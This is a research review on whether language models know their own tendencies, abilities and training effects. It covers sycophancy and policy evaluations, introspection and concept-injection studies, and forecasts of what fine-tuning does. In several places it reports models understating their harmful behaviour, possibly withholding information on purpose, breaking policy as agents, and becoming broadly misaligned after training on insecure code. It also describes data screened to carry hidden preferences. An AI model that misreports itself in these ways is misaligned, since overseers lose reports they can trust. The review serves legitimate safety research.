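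Each evaluation measures how often the model shows a behaviour under many conditions. In the test of sycophancy, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. The researchers had the model predict its rate for each condition and calculated the correlation *r* between predicted and measured rates. A value of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0, because its predictions don't distinguish risky conditions from safe ones.

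| Information available | Model asked about itself | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | AI agents in general: 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | Another model given the same record: 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | AI agents in general: 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged: 0.35 |

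Asked directly, then, models knew almost nothing about where they would misbehave. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject, and it predicted the same of AI assistants in general. Better information helped, but it helped the controls at least as much. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The difference between 0.19 and 0.28 probably isn't, so a model made worse use of its own record than an outsider did. (The outsider was always Claude Sonnet 4, which may simply be a better analyst than some of the smaller models.)

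The figure of 0.35 for other models' answers makes self-prediction look worse than it is, because averaging several models' predictions cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison checks one model's answers at a time against each model's behaviour. A model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, an advantage of only 0.02 for self-prediction.

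This would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would then be nothing for self-knowledge to add. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to it:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*<sub>pool</sub> / *c*)²

Here *r*<sub>pool</sub> is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. For example, if *r*<sub>pool</sub> is 0.6 and *c* is 0.75, the share is 36%. The share was only about 4% for ordinary test performance, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects, so we can learn very little from a failure to show self-knowledge there. The share was as high as 97% on evaluations of whether models acting as agents break policy.

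On the two policy evaluations, asking the model to predict its own behavior from the test questions scored higher than asking it about AI agents in general (0.11 versus −0.09 on one, 0.22 versus 0.02 on the other). But other models' answers about themselves did about as well as the model's own, scoring 0.24 and 0.21. These evaluations are also a hard test, because the model saw only the start of each task and had to guess how a long interaction would go.

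The best sign of self-knowledge came from a different analysis. Without consulting the model, the researchers could predict its rates fairly well from the average behaviour of the other models (*r* = 0.53), so they tested whether the model's own predictions added anything to that average. Direct self-reports added nothing, but predictions the model made with the exact questions added a little (partial correlation of 0.12), mostly on sycophancy and demographic bias. This may reflect some self-knowledge, but a model that understood the questions better than the others did would produce the same result.

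The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models' estimates were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models could see the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On ordinary performance tests, where a high rate is good, models gave higher estimates for themselves, so they weren't just giving lower numbers whenever a question was about them. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than their planned comparisons. It is consistent with one of those, which showed that self-reports understated harmful behaviour overall.

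Frontier models were not clearly better than smaller models at reporting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations where the researchers could compare them, the correlation between direct self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models. The uncertainty is wide (−0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement remains possible. When frontier models did predict their own behaviour better, they also predicted other models' behaviour better.

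Blandfort and Pawar think that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from their training text, and that neither pretraining nor later preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. This would explain why the answers are so consistent and so similar across models. Another possible explanation is that models withhold some of their self-knowledge. On an evaluation of misuse under pressure, models denied nearly all harmful behaviour when the question named any particular model, but gave more varied answers about AI agents in general. This suggests that they were withholding information, though that information also seems to have been general knowledge. The researchers also tried changing the models' incentives to answer honestly, but acknowledge that this can't completely separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

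### Privileged access and second-order computation

A model that predicts its own behavior better than any outsider can would show privileged access. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation of the model's own processing, such as "I produced that answer by guessing".

Everything a language model does depends on its internal activity. When it classifies a film review as positive, it uses an internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody would call this introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the difference between using a representation and introspecting on it to the difference between ordinary and reflective computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values stored in memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act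 on them. Self-simulation meets the condition of privileged access, since the outsider can't easily reproduce the simulated answer, but the model only computes an answer in the ordinary way and then answers a question about its spelling.

Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with random weights also does well on privileged access, although an outsider could estimate the weights from enough of the model's choices. It is unclear whether the experiment meets the second condition, because the model may only have retrieved stored facts about each character.

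Other experiments seemed to show models reporting their internal activity directly. In one by Ji-An and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues re-examined, a model read short descriptions of right and wrong actions. The researchers sorted the descriptions into two groups based on the model's internal activity as it read them. They then showed the model some descriptions with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. Models could do this with accuracy well above chance.

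But the activity reflected the meaning of the text, so a model could learn that one group contained mostly wrong actions and label the rest accordingly. To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues assigned the original right-or-wrong labels at random before using them to find a direction in the model's activity. The direction was still a real feature of that activity, but it no longer matched any obvious property of the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common label. In another version of the task, a simple classifier given only the numerical codes for the input words, before the network had processed them, did at least as well as the model.

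A similar classifier also did at least as well as the model in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. The model was given a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and had to rate how strongly its internal activity favoured the true answer and the false one, each on a three-level scale. Gemma 3 27B was correct 48% of the time for the true answer and 42% for the false one. Singh and colleagues' classifier scored 57% and 50%, although it was given only the names "France" and "Rome", with no sign of any conflict. It may have relied on how common each name is.

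These controls undermine the evidence for privileged access in both experiments. The demand for second-order computation is more open to dispute. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test for it, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. On some theories, people's self-knowledge doesn't involve inner scanning either. A person who is asked whether she believes it will rain may simply consider whether it will rain. Koriat's cue-based account of judgments of learning similarly explains them without inner scanning.

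For anyone who only wants accurate information from a model, privileged access is the more important condition. But how a model produces its report affects when the report will fail. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the network's internal activity exceeds a certain strength. The rule would be reliable as long as only tampering made the activity that strong, but it would give false alarms if anything else had the same effect.

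### Concept injection

The experiments that come closest to testing whether a model can access its internal activity concern its momentary states, not what it has learned. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes them in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To inject the concept of capital letters, for example, the researcher records a model's internal activity on text in capitals, subtracts the activity recorded on a comparison text, and adds the difference to the model's activity during a new conversation. In that conversation, the researcher tells the model that someone may have injected a thought and asks whether it detects one.

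Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named a concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the right strength and location. They reported it before writing anything that could have revealed it, so they weren't inferring it from their own output. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and does not claim to have directly shown that the models represent their own states.

Singh and colleagues argue that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added trials that left the model's internal activity alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had passed a version of the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. This is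 a good reason to doubt that the models detect injections specifically. It doesn't rule out self-monitoring, since a system might correctly detect an unusual internal state without identifying its cause.

An alarm for unusual activity also wouldn't tell the model which concept someone had injected. Lederman and Mahowald, whose work Singh and colleagues cite, found that models often can't identify the concept and guess a common word. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports better results with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied the injections in its output, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information the model recovered about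 which of nine concepts was present rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would be about 3.2 bits, so the model detected something about the specific concept but was far from naming it reliably.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated a year's worth of these experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He found the results messy and concluded that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. Models may also deny having mental states because they identify as AI systems, regardless of what they have detected. Only the companies that make the most promising models can test them this way, and Shiller argues that researchers there now have to show that their models really are different.

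### Single answers and rates

Binder and colleagues' positive result and Blandfort and Pawar's negative one are compatible, because the first concerns single answers and the second concerns rates of behavior. A model produces a single answer in one computation, so it may be able to work out the answer in advance and report one of its properties. A rate, such as giving in to 30% of users, exists only as a pattern across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar draw this distinction themselves, and they leave open whether access to internal activity could support broader self-descriptions. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that models have some access to single responses.

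A sceptic can reply that developers usually need rates, and that a model given the exact test questions could try to imagine its answers and count them. But the models' predictions didn't fit their own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, as they should have if models did this successfully. Reasoning before answering, which gave models a chance to work through the questions, improved their predictions about themselves and about AI agents in general by a similar amount. However, the researchers tested only low-effort reasoning, and some behaviours, such as giving in to pushback, depend on a whole exchange that the model would also have to imagine.

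The same distinction affects what a model could know about its own learning. A feeling of knowing concerns one answer to one question, and the model can use the same internal processes to judge whether it knows the answer as it uses to produce it. To judge how much it has improved, the model would have to compare itself with an earlier version whose weights it no longer has, and to predict its score after another thousand training examples, it would have to anticipate a version that doesn't exist yet. Its present state could provide a clue, for instance if the right answer is already a close second choice, but the model can't simulate its future answers by running its current weights.

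## Can a model tell how much it has learned, and when?

A model can't access its earlier weights, but it can learn about its present ability from its results on tasks. A user may show it past results, or it may test itself. If its estimate of its ability depends on evidence, those results should change it.

### Seeing the results and predicting again

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming jobs. For each job, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned a dollar if it accepted and succeeded, and lost a dollar if it accepted and failed. Its earlier decisions, code, results and profits stayed in the context. The researchers ran 512 series, with jobs chosen so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every job would therefore earn nothing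 on average, as would one that declined them all. A model that knew exactly which jobs it could do would earn 50 cents per offer.

Every model was overconfident, and their average estimates were all still above 50% at the ninth job. GPT-4.1's estimates barely changed and its profit stayed near zero, so it must have failed about as often as it succeeded. Those failures were listed in its context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat. By the fifth job it was accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose.

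Sonnet's AUC did not improve, so it had not become better at telling which jobs it could do. It could already pick the right jobs to some extent, and it profited from that ability once it stopped accepting nearly everything. For example, a model that accepts half the jobs and succeeds on 65% of those earns 15 cents per offer. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their stated chances of success. Many of the models were also risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence could make them decline many more jobs.

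Lowering the average estimate toward 50% takes no special self-knowledge, because anyone could count the successes and failures in the record. If a model declines some jobs, it never sees how they would have gone, so its record can look better than its real ability and keep its estimates too high. This doesn't explain GPT-4.1's high estimates, because its record was about even.

The researchers turned off the models' reasoning in this experiment because a model could otherwise have solved the job before predicting whether it would succeed. Models might revise their estimates better if they could reason about the record.

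### Confidence grows with the attempt

Barkan and colleagues did allow reasoning in another experiment, which used 499 software problems that take many steps to solve. After each step, the model estimated its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

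The Sonnet models' resolution, or how well their confidence separated the problems they would solve from those they would fail, rose at first and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would solve and more slowly on problems they would fail, but it kept rising on the latter and the gap narrowed. Several Sonnet models became better at telling their successes from their failures when the researchers asked them to reflect on the answer they had submitted. Unlike the Sonnet models, most of the OpenAI models improved their resolution as they worked.

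*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in a sketch-guessing game. Each player first guessed what five practice sketches showed and saw the right answers. They then predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right, guessed all 20 without being told the answers, and estimated how many they had got right. The study included 164 human players, and each model played 30 times.

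| Average out of 20 | Predicted beforehand | Correct | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

After playing, people gave more accurate estimates, while both models' estimates got worse. Gemini first predicted that it would get half of the next 20 sketches right, although it would usually have got all five practice sketches wrong if they were as hard for it as the others. After getting about one right, it raised its estimate to 14.

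The models were much better at judging individual sketches. Their confidence in each guess distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, compared with 0.79 for people. Gemini's figure is rough because it made only about 28 correct guesses in all 30 games. ChatGPT tended to be confident about the same words as people (a correlation of 0.88), so its ratings may have reflected which sketches are hard for anyone. It couldn't work out how many it had got right from that alone.

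Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of struggling with a sketch, and that models have no such experience to draw on. Another possibility is that models treat a completed guess as evidence of success. If a model labels a drawing "owl", that answer fits at least some of the lines, and without the correct answer the model has little evidence that it is wrong. This could also explain why the Sonnet models became more confident as their code grew.

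These models date from 2024. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports two years of data in which successive versions of the chatbots were overconfident.

### Mistaking itself for an older model

The latest models make the opposite mistake when asked about their general ability. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, while Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

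The models could identify their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or whether they were large or small. Variengien left out the developer's instructions, which usually supply this information in ordinary chats.

He then gave the models web access and let them write and run code to test their abilities, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be models released after that date. This inference is sensible, but anyone who knew the date could make it, and it doesn't depend on how well the model did in its own tests.

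Variengien describes these as quick experimental results, so they need repeating. His explanation is that models form their picture of themselves mostly from what their training text says about earlier AI systems. Late in training, a model may solve millions of hard problems, but it seems not to remember doing so. This is plausible because that stage rewards solutions and doesn't usually require the model to state its success rate. Text about AI systems is also always older than the model that learns from it, so when AI is improving quickly, a model that relies on such text will underestimate itself even if the text is accurate.

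Students also expect too little from further study, but for a different reason, since they know how they did on the last test.

A model could underestimate its general ability and still be overconfident about a particular task. It might base the first judgment on descriptions of older models and the second on how good its own attempt looks. But Variengien tested newer models than the other researchers, so the difference in results may partly reflect changes in the models.

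### Learning to measure progress

A developer can supply what these models lack by keeping a record of an agent's results and training a predictor on it. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) did this for a small language model learning to play Little-Zoo, a text game. The agent's goals include picking up objects and growing plants, herbivores and carnivores. The harder goals build on the easier ones, since the agent needs water to grow a plant and a plant to feed a herbivore. About 80% of the goals are impossible because a necessary object is missing.

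An agent learns faster if it practises goals on which it is improving, instead of wasting time on those it has mastered or can never reach. To find the goals on which it is improving, it has to track how its ability is changing across thousands of goals.

MAGELLAN estimates this with a second copy of the agent's language model, which has its own adapter and a small network on top. This predictor takes a goal and outputs the probability that the agent will achieve it. It is trained on the results of the agent's most recent attempts, so its estimates follow the agent's current ability. The predictor also learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, so success at growing one plant raises its estimate for other plants.

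The system keeps older copies of the predictor and compares their estimates with the current one:

learning progress = |estimated chance now − estimated chance earlier|

Suppose the estimate for growing a plant has risen from 20% to 50%, while the estimate for picking up a cup has risen from 95% to 96%. The progress scores are 0.30 and 0.01, so the agent will choose the plant 30 times as often, apart from goals it picks at random. An impossible goal that stays at 0% scores 0. The score counts drops as well as gains, so the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting.

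Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with three other ways of choosing goals. One chose at random, one tracked progress on each goal separately, and one tracked progress on expert-defined groups of goals. Each agent made 500,000 attempts at goals from a set of 25,000. Of the three agents that didn't use expert-defined groups, only MAGELLAN's reached a 90% success rate on all four kinds of goal. The agent that used them learned faster, largely because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, which made them easy to avoid.

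For goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's estimates differed from the real success rates by 11 percentage points on average. The average error was 9 points for the method that used expert groups and 53 points for the method that tracked each goal separately. MAGELLAN was least accurate on goals that involved growing carnivores, with an error of 30 points. The method that tracked each goal separately had no error on those goals, but only because it assumed a 0% chance of success for every new goal and its agent never learned to grow carnivores.

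These results come from a language model with only 248 million parameters playing a simple game, and the researchers warn against generalising them to real-world learning. They do show that a system can track its own progress well enough to guide its practice, without privileged access. The predictor learns only from goals and results, so an outsider with the same record could train one just as good. The predictor's only output is a number, and the experiment did not require the agent to describe its progress in words.

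### Up to what date does a model know things?

Analysts often test a language model's financial forecasting on past events. The test is misleading if the model already knows what happened, so they may ask the model what it knows or tell it to answer as if the date were earlier. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested both precautions with 2,226 facts about the US economy, stock prices and Federal Reserve decisions from 1999 to 2026.

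GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the answers. When it said it didn't know an answer, it was still correct 61% of the time. Guessing would have been correct about 27% of the time, so GPT-5 probably knew nearly half of the facts it denied knowing. Most of the other leading models also understated their knowledge.

Some models made the opposite mistake about recent events, claiming to know facts from up to seven quarters after the last period for which their answers showed any real knowledge. Telling a model to answer as of an earlier date removed most of its claims to know the outcome but left its accuracy unchanged, so the knowledge still influenced its answers.

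### Traces of the order of training

A model's internal activity can also carry information about when the model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random string so the model couldn't use what it already knew about the person. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another.

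The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity as it read new questions about these people. They averaged the activity for each of the six groups, and along one direction the averages lined up in the order of training. Other runs with different data gave nearly the same direction. Probes trained on the activity could also identify a person's group, even for people left out of the probe's training data.

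| Question | Source of the answer | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Was this person in the first group or the sixth? | Probe | Over 90% |
| The same, after 30 more rounds of training on all six groups mixed together | Probe | About 63% |
| Did this particular training question come in the first or second stage? | Probe | About 60% |
| Was this person in the first group or the second? | The model's answer, after extra training | 79.8% |

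The signal reflects how much the model trained on a group as well as how recently. Training the model again on one of the earlier groups moved that group to the "most recent" end of the line, and training on a group for 15 rounds instead of five moved it in the same direction. An old fact that the model trained on heavily could therefore look like a recent one. People who never appeared in training were at the other end, so the signal may be related to the "known" and "unknown" features that Ferrando and colleagues found. Confidence and stronger internal activity don't fully explain the signal, because probes still worked well when the researchers matched the groups on measures of both.

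To test whether a model could report this information, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took one that had been trained in two stages and fine-tuned it to answer A or B to questions such as "Which training stage is this alias from?" It then answered correctly for 79.8% of the people left out of the fine-tuning. It couldn't have memorised those answers, and the aliases were random and gave no clue, so it must have used information left by the earlier training.

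This shows that the signal can reach the model's output, but the extra training was much like training a probe. The labelled examples taught the model to connect a pattern in its activity with a letter, which it could do without connecting the pattern with time or knowing that A came before B. The study leaves open whether a model can ever use this information without such training. One test would be to ask an ordinary fine-tuned model, without labelled examples, which of two facts it learned more recently. If it could tell, it might also be able to recognise beliefs that developers had recently trained into it.

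## Can a model predict how further training will change it?

Developers usually discover the side effects of fine-tuning by training a model and then testing it. If the model could predict how a set of examples would change it, developers could revise the examples before training. The model might base its prediction on general knowledge of how training affects language models, or on how it reacts to the examples with its current weights.

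Most research asks a slightly different question, which is whether a language model or a simpler program can predict how training will change some other model. An outside predictor can be very useful without telling us anything about self-knowledge. It also sets the standard for a model's forecasts about itself, because a developer has little reason to ask the model if an outsider does better. (Predicting what new training will erase is a separate problem.)

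### Putting the examples in the prompt

The simplest method is to show the model a sample of the training data and see how it answers other questions. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their context, and the result often resembles the effect of fine-tuning. If a developer plans to train a model to answer legal questions in one sentence, a prompt containing a few one-sentence answers will probably give a good preview of how the trained model would answer another legal question.

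The preview is less reliable for questions unlike the examples. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, which fine-tuning on insecure code can cause but showing the model the same code in a prompt doesn't. A developer who relied on the preview would wrongly conclude that the data affects only programming.

A likely reason is that the model interprets the examples in its context with its old weights. It can take the insecure code as a sign of what this user wants from code and still answer a medical question as it did before. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every question. The easiest change that produces insecure code may be a general shift toward bad behaviour, like the single vector that made a model prefer risky options. Such a shift would also affect the model's medical answers.

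### Training a model on the results of training

Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to teach models to make up for this difference. They kept the same kind of prompt, with examples from one subject followed by a question about another, but trained the model to give the answer it would have given after fine-tuning. With career advice and finance as the two subjects, the procedure works like this:

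1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on bad career advice.
2. Ask the copy how much to invest. It recommends putting everything into the stock market.
3. Show the original model a sample of the career advice and ask it the same question. It replies that it can't give unethical advice.
4. Train the original model to give the copy's answer instead.

The researchers used 100 subjects on which people seek advice. They used 50 for training, which gave 2,500 pairs of subjects, and the other 50 for evaluation. Every test pair included at least one subject that was new to the forecaster. Another model rated how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of the predicted answers with those of fine-tuned models' actual answers.

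The method's predictions for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters were more accurate than those of the simple preview and of two shortcuts that used real results from fine-tuned models. One shortcut ignored the subject of the training data, and the other ignored the subject of the question.

A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters did worse than the shortcuts. Its predictions were badly calibrated, and even their correlation with the real results was no better than that of the shortcut that ignored the training data. But that shortcut was almost perfect for the small model, which means the subject of the fine-tuning made hardly any difference to its answers. This left little to forecast, so the failure is only weak evidence about whether small models can learn to forecast.

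The larger model succeeded at a fairly easy task. After seeing a few results, a person could also guess that bad advice about careers leads to bad advice about money. The researchers therefore tried trivial beliefs and preferences with no obvious connection to one another. A 14-billion-parameter model forecast these effects well too, but many of them still made sense in hindsight. For example, a model that learned to say it dreamed of being an artist also said that it handled stress through creative activities.

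In a harder example, a model learned to answer questions with the former German names of Polish cities, such as Danzig. When asked which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive, it then answered "Poland" and "German". The original model, shown the training examples, answered Ukraine and Russia. The trained forecaster no longer gave these ordinary answers, but its own, Belgium and Montenegro, were also wrong.

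The real test would be whether a model can predict side effects of training that people can't foresee. The researchers tried to reproduce several known cases and to create new ones, but no such side effects appeared in their models, which had at most 14 billion parameters. They suspect the models were too small.

Even where it works, the trained forecaster only answers the test question as the fine-tuned model would. It doesn't describe how training would change it, so someone else has to compare that answer with its usual one. The researchers think a little more training might let it answer a direct question, such as what would happen if it learned to write insecure Python, but they haven't tested this.

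### Adding the training data to the model's activity

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, also estimate the effects of training without changing the weights. They run the model on each training example and record its internal activity at the last token. They then average these recordings over the dataset, separately for each layer of the network, and add the averages to the model's activity while it answers a test question:

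new activity = usual activity + α × average activity on the training data

The number α sets the strength of the addition. If the examples share a faint signal, averaging should preserve it while canceling many of the differences between examples.

Wang and colleagues tested this on datasets that give a model a hidden preference, such as a liking for pandas or Ronald Reagan. People and language models had screened the examples to remove any sign of the preference, so neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, which read the data, found any. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place.

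| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method predicted only a small part of a huge increase, and for New York it predicted a rise when the preference actually fell. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also made the preference for New York almost disappear, so the drop probably had little to do with the hidden signal. The method also underestimated the effect on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. It predicted that the model would choose pandas 23.2% of the time after training, but the actual rate was 63.4%.

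Predictions can also overestimate the change. Wang and colleagues predicted that fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on harmless instructions that didn't mention safety would raise its rate of unsafe answers from 40.8% to 52.1%. When they fine-tuned it, the rate rose to only 44.9%.

Even these figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model can't know which value will be best. Raising α doesn't fix the underestimates either, because the model starts to produce repetitive nonsense at a strength of about 3. Fine-tuning makes many small changes that build on one another, and adding one fixed vector probably can't reproduce their combined effect.

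The procedure takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it could serve as a quick warning. But the developer must already suspect a particular side effect, since they would otherwise have no reason to ask about, for example, pandas. The forecast comes from the model's reaction to the data, which the researchers infer from its altered answers rather than from the model's own report.

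### Forecasting scores and training curves

Predicting how well a model will score on a test is easier than predicting how its behaviour will change. *TuneAhead* predicts a model's score after fine-tuning, using a program that combines a description of the dataset, including its size, diversity and repetition, with measurements from a short trial run, such as how steadily the training proceeds. The researchers collected more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and held back 370 for testing. On those, the program's typical error (the root mean square) was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of its predictions were within 3 points of the real score.

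This program has an advantage over a model that has only read the data, because its trial run measures how the weights begin to change.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, asked whether language models can forecast a training run that has already started. They showed eleven models the first 20% of each of 682 real runs, together with its settings, a description and some of its code. The models then predicted the rest of the curve. Usually this was the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. For most of the reinforcement learning runs, in which a model earns rewards for good outputs, it was the average reward. Zhao and colleagues scored each forecast against the assumption that the curve would stay where it was:

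skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value)

A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means a forecast no better than repeating the last value. On pretraining and fine-tuning runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65, only slightly better than the 0.62 scored by a curve-fitting program given only the numbers. The advantage was much larger on noisy rewards, where Claude scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison scored 0.13.

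These results probably don't come from remembering published runs. On 129 runs that began after the researchers had fixed the models and prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both had a skill of about 0.74, although most of these runs had smooth curves that are easy to predict.

The models' predictions also reflect some knowledge of how training works. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model 72 times, and in half of the runs they froze part of the network after the end of the loss curve shown to the models. They then asked the models which of two runs would finish with the lower loss. With a description of the change, both models got all 36 pairs right, whereas picking the run that was ahead when the visible curve ended was right for 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. In a second set of runs,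 where the described change sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, the models were still right on at least 35 of 36 pairs.

### When more information makes a forecast worse

Forecasters often did better when given a run's settings and description along with the curve than with the curve alone, especially when the early part of the curve was misleading. For instance, developers often raise the size of the weight updates gradually at the start of training, and a curve that looks flat during this period may fall later. On pretraining runs where this period covered at least half of the visible curve, the extra information cut Claude Opus 5's error by about a third.

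On fine-tuning runs, however, the same kind of information lowered Claude's skill by 0.19. Zhao and colleagues traced about three quarters of this drop to 50 runs that made several passes, or epochs, through their training data. On these runs, Claude's skill fell from 0.565 with only the curve to 0.007 with the full information.

Knowing the number of epochs seems to have misled Claude. Repeated passes let a model memorise its training data, which lowers the loss on that data. When Claude knew the number of epochs, 43 of its 47 explanations mentioned memorisation or overfitting, compared with two when it saw only the curve. When it knew the number, it also typically predicted a fall in loss 2.71 times as large as the real one. In one run of ten epochs, the loss was 0.625 at the cutoff and 0.526 at the end. Claude predicted 0.535 from the curve alone but 0.210 with the full information.

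GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted a larger fall when it had this information, but its adjustment was smaller and improved its forecasts. In the same run, its forecast went from 0.589 to 0.529, which was almost exactly right. Claude therefore seems to have applied a sound general belief much too strongly. Kornell and Bjork's students made the opposite mistake by allowing too little for further study. But the evidence about Claude is only an association, because Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the forecasts with the number of epochs removed.

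Past results helped more. When the researchers added the full curves of three similar runs to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves fell by 39%. A model with only 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 918 earlier runs, roughly matched Claude Opus 5 on loss curves, but on rewards it did worse than repeating the last value.

No forecaster could reliably spot runs that were about to fail. When shown the log up to 2% of the planned training before the failure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol separated failing from healthy runs with an AUC of 0.73. In a more realistic test, where the program had to raise an alarm during training, the best general method caught 41% of failures and raised false alarms on about a fifth of the healthy runs.

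### Forecasting misalignment from the data

A developer can't tell from a falling loss whether a model is becoming dishonest. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset will make a certain failure more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The correct answer is yes only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than the changes caused by harmless fine-tuning.

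The forecasters saw 100 training examples, a description of the model and the definition of the failure. The researchers held back the five most capable of the 17 models and some of the datasets for the final test.

| Forecaster | AUC (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|
| The model about to undergo fine-tuning | 0.448 |
| Best of 17 leading models (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
| Inkling, an open-weight model | 0.553 |
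| Inkling after training on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with four summary scores | 0.785 |
| A simple formula using the same four scores | 0.801 |

The leading models did poorly when simply asked for a probability. They did much better with four numbers: how often the failure had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs, how consistently the data pushes toward it, how strongly the data pushes toward bad behaviour of any kind, and how often the model already shows the failure. A language model reads the dataset to produce the second and third numbers, and a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, combines all four.

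GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score was 0.206, where lower is better, compared with 0.134 for the formula. Stating 22% every time, roughly the share of test cases where the answer was yes, would score about 0.17.

Training Inkling on earlier outcomes improved its ranking of the cases only when it was trained on the results alone. When it was trained on its own written reasoning instead, its Brier score improved slightly, from 0.190 to 0.177, but its AUC was 0.542, no better than before. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern when models predicted which research ideas would work. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the results of past ideas raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 77%, but training it on its own reasoning didn't help. Records of how past training turned out may therefore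 improve a model's predictions more than extra reasoning does.

The formula relies almost entirely on the dataset's strongest push toward any one kind of bad behaviour. That makes sense for emergent misalignment, where one narrow flaw can cause many different failures. It also means the formula predicts much harm only when the dataset looks bad to a careful reader.

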